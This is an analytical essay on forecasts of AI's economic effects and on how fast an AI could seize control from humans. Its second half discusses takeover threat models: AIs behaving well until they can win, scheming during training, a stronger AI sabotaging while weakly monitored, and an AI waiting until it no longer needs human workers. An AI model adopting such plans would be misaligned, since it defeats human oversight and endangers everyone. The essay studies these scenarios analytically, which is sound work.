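Governments restrict many technologies that work. Amodei says regulation or misplaced fear greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. In the United States, companies can't sell new drugs or many medical devices until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence. The EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on AI in high-risk uses.

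AI could prepare an application in minutes and help officials read it. But it can't make a legislature meet more often or shorten a consultation if the law gives the public 60 days to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that all the technology of the past century had arrived when it did, but that people had been awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They worry that people would make bad decisions under this pressure. People might also refuse to decide so quickly, which would delay the technology.

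Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could stop one. If one US state banned the robots, investors would build in another. If the US banned them, China could end up with a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, they would have to stop everyone else from developing or importing the technology, even though any country that allowed it would become much richer within a few years.

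His argument is stronger for factories than for medicine. A permissive country could build robots and export them, but a drug approved there would still need approval everywhere else. AI might also be easier to control at first than he suggests, since five companies own most of the world's AI compute and a few governments could restrict what those companies allow on their chips.

### Adoption by firms

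Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after they rearranged their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

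"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes four steps between a technical advance and its effect on society. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. The last two steps depend on how fast people can change their habits, so faster research does little to shorten them.

A later post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology warns against confusing access with use. ChatGPT offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to a huge number of people at once. Almost a year later, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

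Binder replies that human-level AI would spread more like a wave of skilled immigrants than like cars or railways. A company doesn't need to reorganize to hire one more accountant. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* likewise argues that digital workers could take over existing jobs directly.

A capable AI could speed up its own adoption in remote work. An AI that can do any remote job can also read the manuals, ask colleagues what the manuals leave out, and write the software that connects it to the company's systems. It could help plan the kind of reorganisation that took factory managers decades of trial and error. New companies could also start with AI workers and have nothing to reorganise. But managers at existing companies would still have to decide to trust the AI, and many would be deciding whether to give up their own jobs. In banking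 or medicine, a new company would also need a licence before it could compete.

### Three forecasts

Amodei expects AI to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He assumes an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies that work 10 to 100 times as fast as people and can direct experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants.

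He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have been made years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams of AIs could work on them at the same time.

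Amodei allows about a year for each attempt to develop an effective drug from start to finish, and expects a few attempts at each treatment. Three attempts in a row would take three years, which fits easily into a decade. He is very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time.

In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which repeats his earlier definition of powerful AI word for word, this time to discuss its dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough to handle such power.

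MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar forecast for technology as a whole. They calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce as much progress as a century at the recent rate. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows 10-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort, so they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

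The allowance for experiments is the weakest step, because it assumes that more thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. If thought and experiments substitute for each other only as well as labour and capital do in US manufacturing, unlimited thinking with a fixed number of experiments speeds up research about sixfold, less than the tenfold needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the number of experiments to grow too, first as people move into laboratory work and later as robots take it over, so their forecast depends partly on how soon that happens.

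They also point out that the average rate of progress across fields can rise tenfold even if some fields make no progress, because rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for slow progress in particle physics or drug development. But a century of progress in mathematics wouldn't by itself cure a disease or build a power station.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades, as those of electricity and computers did. They don't deny that AI methods may improve very quickly, but they think the obstacles to faster change are mostly outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving itself.

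The three forecasts are partly about different things. Amodei forecasts discoveries and treatments in biology, MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast technology in general, and Narayanan and Kapoor forecast changes in the economy and society. Scientists could discover cures for most cancers within ten years while offices and factories took another thirty to reorganise. Amodei notes that doctors usually adopt new drugs once they are available, whereas many other useful technologies spread slowly.

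There is also a real disagreement about whether an AI can become good at a job before anyone uses it for that job. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares Narayanan and Kapoor's view with *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor think capable systems develop through repeated cycles of research, products and practical use. If they're right, AI can't be ready for every job on the day a laboratory finishes training it.

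Anyone who measures the delay from when human-level AI exists has already assumed that those cycles are largely complete. That removes most of the delay from building usable products, but not the delays from trials on people, legislation and reorganisation. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their AI as Normal Technology newsletter that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. One critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts much of what they say about slow adoption but thinks they use it to understate AI's impact.

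### The economists' case

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that AI may well raise that rate, but slowly, because production depends on its weak links, the tasks that remain slow when others speed up. For example, a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one person could use in the 1970s, but its user still has to decide what to calculate.

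*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, summarises two of Jones's calculations. If all software became free and unlimited, the economy would grow by about 2 percent, because software makes up 2 percent of it. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which Jones takes to be half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by 19 percent.

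Davidson's economic model gives a fourfold increase for much the same change, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how easily other inputs can substitute for what is still scarce. Both estimates cover one-off gains with existing technology and leave out anything the AI might invent, including robots that could do the rest of the work.

The model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) includes invention. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. Every task is essential, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people. Machines keep improving faster than people do, so growth accelerates as machines take over more tasks.

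If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without the acceleration. If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. In slides Jones presented in May 2026, a later version of the fast case has growth of 13 percent by 2040.

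The data behind these figures are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when firms had automated them, which they call a "heroic measurement". A bigger limitation is that neither scenario starts with an AI that can do all remote work. Both extend past rates of automation into the future, whereas human-level AI could take over a very large number of tasks at once. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because its author thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

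*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. 80,000 Hours says more bluntly that most arguments against explosive growth amount to arguments that robots won't be able to replace workers. That goes a little too far, since an economy could have excellent robots and still be short of land, permits or experimental results, but it does apply to models in which people always have to do some of the work.

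Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the debate over whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. The main argument in favour is that labour would no longer be scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was not justified. Regulation and physical bottlenecks were among the questions they left open.

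### Evidence from 2026

So far, AI has had a modest effect on most businesses. A quarter of US firms use it, though more than 60 percent do in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies saw any effect on their operating profit, no more than the year before. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth, and in July 2026 it reported no decisive evidence of a transformation.

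Employment in radiology also fits the idea of weak links. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The Mayo Clinic, a leading US hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but Prospect reports that the clinic has 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Radiologists do more than read scans, and cheaper scan-reading may have made the rest of their work more valuable.

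Software has changed much faster. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent in about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. By that estimate, the project went three to seven times as fast.

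Binder notes that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. A proof needs no laboratory, patients or licence, and a computer can often check it. Programmers can likewise test new code within minutes. AI has therefore shortened work most in fields where none of the four delays applies. We would expect this from Amodei's reasoning about scarcity, but it is little evidence of how far AI could speed up a drug trial.

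Narayanan and Kapoor also made a more easily tested prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting political events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems and found a statistical tie. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 a little over a year earlier. The prediction hasn't failed yet, but AI has closed nearly all of the gap that supported it.

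We can't use the adoption figures to tell which of the three forecasts is right. Firms in 2026 were adopting tools that still needed a lot of supervision, so we would expect slow adoption under all three. A better test would be how quickly firms hand over whole jobs to AI once it can do them reliably, and software companies are probably the first place to look.

### A later start or slower growth?

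Suppose output could double every year and so grow a thousandfold in ten years. If adoption delayed the start by ten years, the same increase would take 20 years. If a lasting obstacle held growth to 10 percent a year, it would take 72 years.

Binder argues that slow adoption only delays an industrial explosion. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, from his technical series, gives the reasoning in mathematical form. Let *s* be the share of output that people invest in automated industry each year, *g* the rate at which that industry can grow by itself, and *k* the amount of capital needed for each unit of yearly output. Output first doubles after

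ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) / *g* years.

Reluctant investors make *s* smaller, but *s* appears only inside the logarithm. If automated industry can double every year, investing a tenth as much delays the first doubling by at most 3.3 years and doesn't change the later growth rate.

A five-year delay after human-level AI arrives matters a great deal if the first doubling would otherwise take four years. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error because nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but that comparison doesn't help estimate how long the change would take after it arrives.

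A delay that recurs in every round of growth also lowers the growth rate. In Binder's equation for construction delays, an economy whose new machines take six months to enter service doubles every 14 months. If permits added 18 months to every project, it would double every 22 months for as long as they were required. Similarly, if each generation of medical treatments needs a five-year trial before researchers can design the next, they get two generations in a decade, however intelligent they are.

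Tasks that people always have to do would limit growth even more. Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which they never learn the last 3 percent of tasks. Growth explodes in the first and eventually falls to a low rate in the second. But in their slower scenario, the two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so ordinary growth statistics can't show in advance which one an economy is heading for.

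Slow adoption can also leave some countries behind others. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models poorer economies that follow the leading ones at a fixed lag while growth keeps rising. At 2 percent growth, a country ten years behind the leader produces about 18 percent less per person. If output doubled every year, that country would produce about a thousandth as much per person as the leader.

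These delays apply to benefits more than to harm. Jones points out that building something valuable requires every link in a chain to work, so breaking one link can be enough to destroy it. Someone with an AI that was superhuman at software engineering could use it to hack a bank or a virology laboratory without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

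## How quickly could an AI take control from humans, and what would it need to keep running?

An AI trying to take control of the world wouldn't have to wait for customers, licences or clinical trials. But people would resist once they noticed, and its hardware would depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that people run.

Estimates of how long a takeover would take are hard to compare because they measure the time to different events. An AI may be able to defeat humanity well before it tries to. People may lose any realistic chance of stopping it while they still seem to be in charge. An AI might also rule the world for years before it could survive without human workers. The shortest estimates mostly cover how soon an AI could become more powerful than humanity, while the longest also include the time until it no longer needs people.

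### Numbers and coordination

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than skilled people could still defeat humanity if they worked together to do it. He assumes the AIs have human-like research and planning abilities, and doesn't discuss why they would want to overthrow humanity.

Karnofsky thinks the compute used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could do highly paid work, spend the income on renting more chips, and find ways to run more copies on each chip. Their numbers and wealth might eventually rival humanity's. Karnofsky compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet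 who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people even though they couldn't set foot here.

Karnofsky accepts that people could make a takeover harder by switching off the servers, but he expects companies to have put AIs to work throughout the economy by then, because it is profitable. The AIs could behave well while their numbers grew, much as a discontented population avoids an uprising until it has a real chance of winning. He expects some warning signs but doubts they would leave much time to react.

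His figure of several hundred million assumes a training run far larger than any so far. Estimates based on the text that existing models produce reach hundreds of millions only with generous assumptions or by counting most of the world's chips.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, points out that the training run in his scenario would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's yearly output. It therefore predicts that governments will pay for the first human-level AI and direct what it does. The reply also questions how useful hundreds of millions of AI copies would be, since a manager who suddenly received even a million new employees would have to write job descriptions, create a hierarchy and stop people getting in each other's way. Turning the copies' ideas into products would take further rounds of building and testing, and the first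 developer might have only six months to two years before rivals had similar systems. The reply still describes a takeover as plausible, and doubts that it would require so many copies.

Karnofsky's argument depends more on whether AIs cooperate than on how many there are. In reply to the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so none can dominate the others, he says this doesn't help if the AIs cooperate with each other against people, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs compared with humans. That follows from his assumption, but if half the AIs stayed loyal to their owners, they would fight on the human side. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 AXRP interview, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is unsure whether misaligned AIs from different companies would cooperate, and says it would depend on how similar their goals were.

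### Days, months or years

Byrnes gives one of the shortest estimates. He imagines a superintelligence that appears in a world much like today's and needs no more than about one chip to match a human mind. He thinks it could gain money, computing power and human help on a global scale within days or weeks, even without exotic technology. His estimate assumes a sudden jump in ability and very low hardware requirements. If the first superhuman AI needs a large cluster, as the history of language models suggests, it could run in far fewer places, and their owners could switch it off.

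In a discussion with a critic, Byrnes asked why an AI couldn't become a dictator, given that Joseph Stalin became one with ordinary human intelligence. The critic replied that Stalin was willing to wait a long time, already held a powerful post, and took over a country that other people kept supplied. The critic expects a successful AI takeover to happen similarly. Stalin's example supports Byrnes's view that an AI could gain control without building its own economy, but not that it could do so in weeks.

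In an article for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Davidson estimates that AI would take less than a year to go from matching the average researcher at a leading company at AI research to being able to easily overthrow humanity. He imagines the company expanding its research workforce from hundreds of people to tens of millions of AIs, with progress becoming extremely fast but staying continuous.

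This estimates when AI would be capable of a takeover, not how long the takeover would take. It also assumes that only a few years of progress at the recent pace separate the abilities of an expert researcher from the ability to overpower everyone. Nobody has measured how much progress that would take. In Davidson and Houlden's later forecast, making ten years of progress in one year is much less likely than making three years of progress in one year. Davidson adds that companies could choose not to use AI to speed up its own development, and that they are more likely to be cautious if they make specific, verifiable commitments in advance.

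Lifland recalls that in Joshua Clymer's scenario *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, the AI attacks before it can fully support itself and then makes deals with countries that agree to help it. The AI therefore doesn't have to wait for robots to replace human workers, but it still needs enough people to cooperate afterwards.

*AI 2027* describes a slower takeover. In the ending where companies keep racing, AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027, robots build up industry in 2028 and 2029, and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. Lifland told AXRP that the point of no return comes at the end of 2027, more than two years before most people would notice that they had lost control.

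In this scenario, people lose control mainly by handing decisions to the AI. The company believes its AI is probably safe and finds that it makes better decisions than the executives do. Within months, the AI is making nearly all the strategic decisions. Governments adopt it a little later, under pressure from rivals who already use it. The speed of such a takeover depends on how quickly people trust AI with important decisions, which could be slow in a cautious organisation and fast in one racing against rivals.

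Compute is one reason the misaligned AI in *AI 2027* stays with its company. By late 2027, it has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed to design its successor, and it would lose most of that research capacity if it left. Lifland thinks an AI on its own would improve more slowly than the AIs still inside leading companies, because those companies control most of the suitable chips.

Lifland thinks a superintelligence would then wait until 2030 because people are very unlikely to take back control, so it has little to lose by waiting, and it wants to be extremely confident that its factories and power stations can keep going without them. He doesn't think it would hurry to reach more galaxies, because the few that the expansion of the universe puts out of reach each year are a tiny loss compared with everything it could still reach. Waiting carries some risk from rare events such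 as a solar flare.

Lifland says he and his co-authors didn't think much about the exact dates and don't feel strongly about them. He also finds it odd for an AI to be confident enough in its power to wait while still doubting its industry too much to act. Two years is fast for building that industry. In Binder's model, electricity output takes about four years to double with realistic construction delays, even when robots can do all the work. An AI that insisted on being independent of humans before acting might therefore have to wait longer than the one in *AI 2027*.

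### The logistics objection

Byrnes's critic thinks an AI attempting a takeover would find it easier to defeat people than to automate enough of the economy that people no longer matter. Chips need electricity, and the critic expects power grids to fail within days or weeks if nobody maintains them. Robots need spare parts that come through long supply chains. A takeover that destroyed trade and industry would also destroy what the AI needed to grow.

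Industry also depends on the unwritten knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In a debate with Ajeya Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everybody who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, but their machines and textbooks remain (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers each know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

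Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on much of this knowledge already, because chip factories can't keep up with demand and automating them would be very profitable. A more general AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Both replies assume that the AI has had time to learn while the factories were still running, or can get by for a while with factories that run badly.

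The logistics objection is strong against a sudden takeover in which everyone dies, but much weaker if people keep working. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for essential physical tasks. Similarly, human conquerors have often left a defeated country's farmers and engineers in their jobs.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar reply in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect an AI to use human computers, robots and laboratories until it has built something better, so it wouldn't have to create a supply chain from nothing, as early humans did. It could use existing robots to build more efficient robot factories, then use those for the next stage, until it no longer needed people.

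Even if this reply is right, the AI would still depend on people for some time. That dependence would be more dangerous for the AI if its workers knew they were working for it. Power-station staff, for example, could refuse to work if they knew that an AI had seized control. In *AI 2027*, most people think the robots are being built for their benefit, so they have no reason to stop working.

Byrnes argues that an AI could survive even if everyone died. He imagines an AI as clever as von Neumann running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips reportedly last for decades. The robots could collect more chips and panels from empty buildings, and each additional chip could run another copy of the AI. The copies could then take as long as they needed to restart industry. A critic had estimated that recovery from such a collapse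 would take 300 to 3,000 years or more, but had assumed that the AI relied on the power grid. The critic agreed that an AI with solar panels could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

The example only works if the AI fits on one chip. Cannell calculated that holding even one brain-sized network would take about 1,000 GPUs. Two robots would have to connect and power all of them before the AI could think.

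Byrnes also argues that the AI could use a much simpler chip industry than today's, which people have optimised for cost. Machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons are far easier to build than the most advanced printing machines and draw finer details, but they are very slow. An AI with no competitors could make up for that by filling enormous warehouses with millions of them, which a human company would never do. The AI would need less expertise this way, but it would have to build a great deal of equipment.

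### How few people would be enough?

AI systems are self-sufficient if they can keep their own power, chips and machines going without humans. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets a strict test, which is whether the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair their power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To keep growing, they would also need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips and build new power stations. They would have to find substitutes when materials ran out and cope with any pollution they caused.

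Cotra thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra, like Binder, thinks these are limited more by their software than by their hardware. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too. Human hands have a fine sense of touch, and a human body can work for decades and heal itself, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week costs too much to keep running. He also points to delivery robots that seemed ready for widespread use six years ago. They worked well, but the company that makes them has grown much more slowly than he expected.

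Even with a good design, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Factories that made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production every year would take a little over 13 years to make 100 million, which is within Lee's range. In Binder's model, the number reaches hundreds of millions in eight years because robots help to build the factories. Lee's forecast would be too slow if robots started doing this early, but they would start later if they constantly broke down. Cotra thinks AIs might skip this stage by inventing tiny, biologically inspired machines that copy themselves.

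An AI could become much less dependent on people long before it was fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AIs running takes tens of millions of people, on the order of 1 percent of the world's working-age population. AI could reduce that number by running more machines itself and guiding unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could replace everyone.

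It is less clear how far the number of people needed could fall. Cotra suggests that a large population of AIs might eventually need millions of robots but only a few thousand people. Lee doubts it, because the remaining jobs would be spread all over the world. If robots did 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would still have to be there to do the rest. He thinks the total might be millions of people, or even hundreds of millions.

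The number of people an AI would need matters because tens of millions of workers need a functioning society, with food, housing, transport and some reason to keep working. An AI that relied on them would have to govern that society. If it needed only a few thousand people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough. Cotra and Lee both think researchers should track how quickly automation spreads, and Cotra wants someone to work out how many people each stage of AI production still requires.

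### The compute that survives a takeover

An AI that took over quickly might end up with less compute than one that waited. The world's AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months, which is about an 11-fold increase in two years. If a takeover stopped chip production and a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, 81 percent of the original compute would be left after two years. An AI that waited those two years before taking control of the world's chips would have about 13 times as much, if growth continued at the same rate.

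The surviving AIs could make up for some of the loss by improving their software to run more copies on each chip, but Cotra expects them to run out of such improvements eventually. After that, they could grow only by producing more hardware.

How much compute an AI would need to keep running depends on how much hardware each mind needs. Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic rents from xAI, has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If Byrnes is right that a mind needs only a tenth of an H100, Colossus 1 could run 3 million minds. At the top of Carlsmith's main range, where each mind needs 100 H100s, it could run only 3,000. Three million skilled workers with robots might be able to rebuild a chip industry, but 3,000 would find it much harder to cover all the necessary specialities, even if each were brilliant.

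A fast takeover is therefore easiest for an AI that needs little hardware or leaves human industry intact. If it needs large clusters and expects to destroy the economy that supports them, it has a strong reason to wait until robots can maintain everything it needs to keep running.

### What a head start is worth

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). An AI could have such an advantage, and so could a company or government that controlled the AI. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the opponents. The online reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

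A head start in time becomes a lead in output when industry is growing. Suppose two countries start out equal and follow the same path, but one starts *L* years earlier. If output doubles every *D* years, the leader produces

2^(*L*/*D*)

times as much as the follower. With a doubling time of one year, a two-year lead means 2^2, or four times the output.

| Head start | Output doubles every 30 years | Every year | Every month |
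|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.01 times the follower's | 1.2 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 1.01 times | 1.4 times | 64 times |
| 1 year | 1.02 times | 2 times | about 4,000 times |
| 2 years | 1.05 times | 4 times | about 17 million times |

In recent history, countries have taken about 30 years to double their output, and at that pace a two-year lead hardly matters. The same lead would be overwhelming if industry doubled every month, though nobody knows whether industry can grow that fast.

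The fourfold lead holds only if both sides start with equal output and output is already doubling every year. A country that started with a quarter of its rival's output would only draw level. In Binder's model, the first doubling takes about four years, so a two-year lead at the start would amount to less than half a doubling.

If both countries' economies keep doubling every year, a leader that starts four times as large stays four times as large. But if growth accelerates as an economy gets larger, which Forethought considers plausible after full automation, the lead widens. For example, suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, and the leader starts out twice as large as the follower. Mathematically, the leader's output becomes infinite at a definite date. Halfway to that date, the leader is three times as large as the follower, and nine tenths of the way there,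 it is 11 times as large. Real growth would hit physical limits first, but the leader might already be far ahead by then.

Whether four times a rival's output would be decisive depends on where the extra output comes from. In a podcast, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought discuss the idea that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Output has taken about 30 years to double in the past, so by the same reasoning a fourfold lead would be worth 60 years. That reasoning only works if the extra output comes from better technology. A country that had just built four times as many of the same factories could make four times as many of the same weapons, which might not be enough against an opponent that could still do unacceptable damage in return.

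The same head start can give an AI a much larger advantage in software than in industry. In *AI 2027*, the rival Chinese company is only two months behind. If industrial output doubled every year, a two-month lead would give the leader 12 percent more output. But researchers in the scenario warn that years of AI progress are happening in weeks, so the same two months could separate two very different levels of intelligence. The leading AI would then have a large advantage in planning, persuasion and computer security, but almost none in anything that has to be manufactured.

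### When a lead disappears

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow all the others. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely and had similar AI, their combined economy would be larger and would grow faster. Forethought therefore concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world by itself. Britain's share rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and a similar gain relative to the rest of the world would raise the United States' share to about 70 percent.

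A single company would have to grow much more to overtake the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, it acquires $1 trillion of machines and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else in nine months, it would have to double its capital every month. If its capital doubled every year, this would take more than eight and a half years, even if nobody else grew. Its rivals would probably have comparable AI long before then, and its government would have strong reasons to intervene.

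Followers can also copy the leader. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more compute per answer. Forethought thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Other countries can take apart a robot or chip they buy, and they can train their own AIs on the output of a leading one. Whichever country leads, much of the world's manufacturing takes place elsewhere, so AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign factories build the new machines. A government could try to stop this, but it would give up a lot of income.

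A rival can catch up in AI capability and still fall behind economically, because copying a model doesn't provide the chips to run it or the factories to use it in. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post introducing a RAND report of the same name, makes this point about DeepSeek's R1 model, which appeared to match leading American systems in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates two blocs, one with a head start of 3 to 24 months. The leader's advantage faded in about 20 percent of 4,000 runs, regardless of the head start's length. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. This outcome was more common with longer head starts.

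These percentages depend on the wide ranges Sytsma chose for the unknown quantities, so they aren't probabilities. He drew evenly from one of those ranges, which made a technological lead self-reinforcing in about five eighths of the runs. Those runs account for 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps, and even in them the gap took about ten years on average to develop. The model also assumes that people can deploy AI reliably and never lose control of it, so it applies to rivalry between countries and not to a takeover by an AI.

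Sytsma's results suggest that followers should act early. Sytsma tested what happened if a follower restricted the leader's access to chips and infrastructure once the leader was five times as rich. When technological leads were self-reinforcing, the strongest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12 percent of cases, compared with about 25 percent if they began early. When leads weren't self-reinforcing, the strongest restrictions prevented that gap in 93 percent of cases, even if they began late.

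Defenders with their own AI could prevent a takeover without having as many chips as the attacker, but comparing the two sides' computing power shows how large a software lead the attacker might need. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If an AI controlled 15 percent and defenders could use all the rest, the AI would have to get nearly six times as much work from each chip to match them. At the recent pace of software progress, that gain would take about 15 months. An intelligence explosion could produce it much faster. A smaller lead might be enough if attack were easier than defence, or if defenders were slow to act together.

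Lifland thinks that having several companies with similar AIs would make it harder for a rogue AI to succeed by itself, because the others could help watch for it. This only works if those other AIs serve their owners. In *AI 2027*, a company uses a weaker AI to monitor a stronger one, and it finds signs of sabotage, but the evidence is circumstantial. The company is afraid to stop using the stronger AI because a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and the committee in charge votes six to four to continue.

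## How does the answer depend on what the AI wants and when it acts?

In *AI 2027*, the AI is able to defeat humanity about two years before it does so. Estimates of how quickly an AI could take control, or how quickly an automated industry could grow, are therefore only minimums. The actual time also depends on whether the AI, or whoever commands it, has a reason to act, and to act soon.

### What the AI would have to want

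People who expect a fast takeover usually start from instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. If so, an AI might seek power whatever it ultimately wants. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what an agent with randomly chosen goals would probably do. He finds some truth in the idea, but proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give unless we know its goals. For example, a fortune may be more useful than a majority in parliament to an AI that wants factories, but less useful to one that wants to change the law. The idea predicts behaviour better when an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal.

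The case for a fast takeover therefore depends on further assumptions. The AI's goals must extend far enough into the future that a takeover would help achieve them, and more resources must always help too. The AI must care little whether people consent. Its copies, and perhaps other AIs, must work together. An AI that lacked one of these traits might never try to transform the world, even if it could do so in months.

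In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith illustrates a short time horizon with an AI that has five minutes to fetch coffee. If it can't take over the world in that time, a takeover won't help it. In his report on scheming AIs, which behave well during training in order to gain power later, he imagines one that wants gold coins over the next six months but couldn't escape human control for at least a year, so it has no reason to plan an escape. Companies will want AIs that can plan over years, to help a business grow or manage a pension, but he doesn't think this gives them much reason to build AIs whose goals have no time limit.

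A fast takeoff also makes short-term goals more dangerous, because an AI needs less patience. If progress became four times as fast, the AI that wants gold coins might be able to escape after three months and have another three months to use its freedom.

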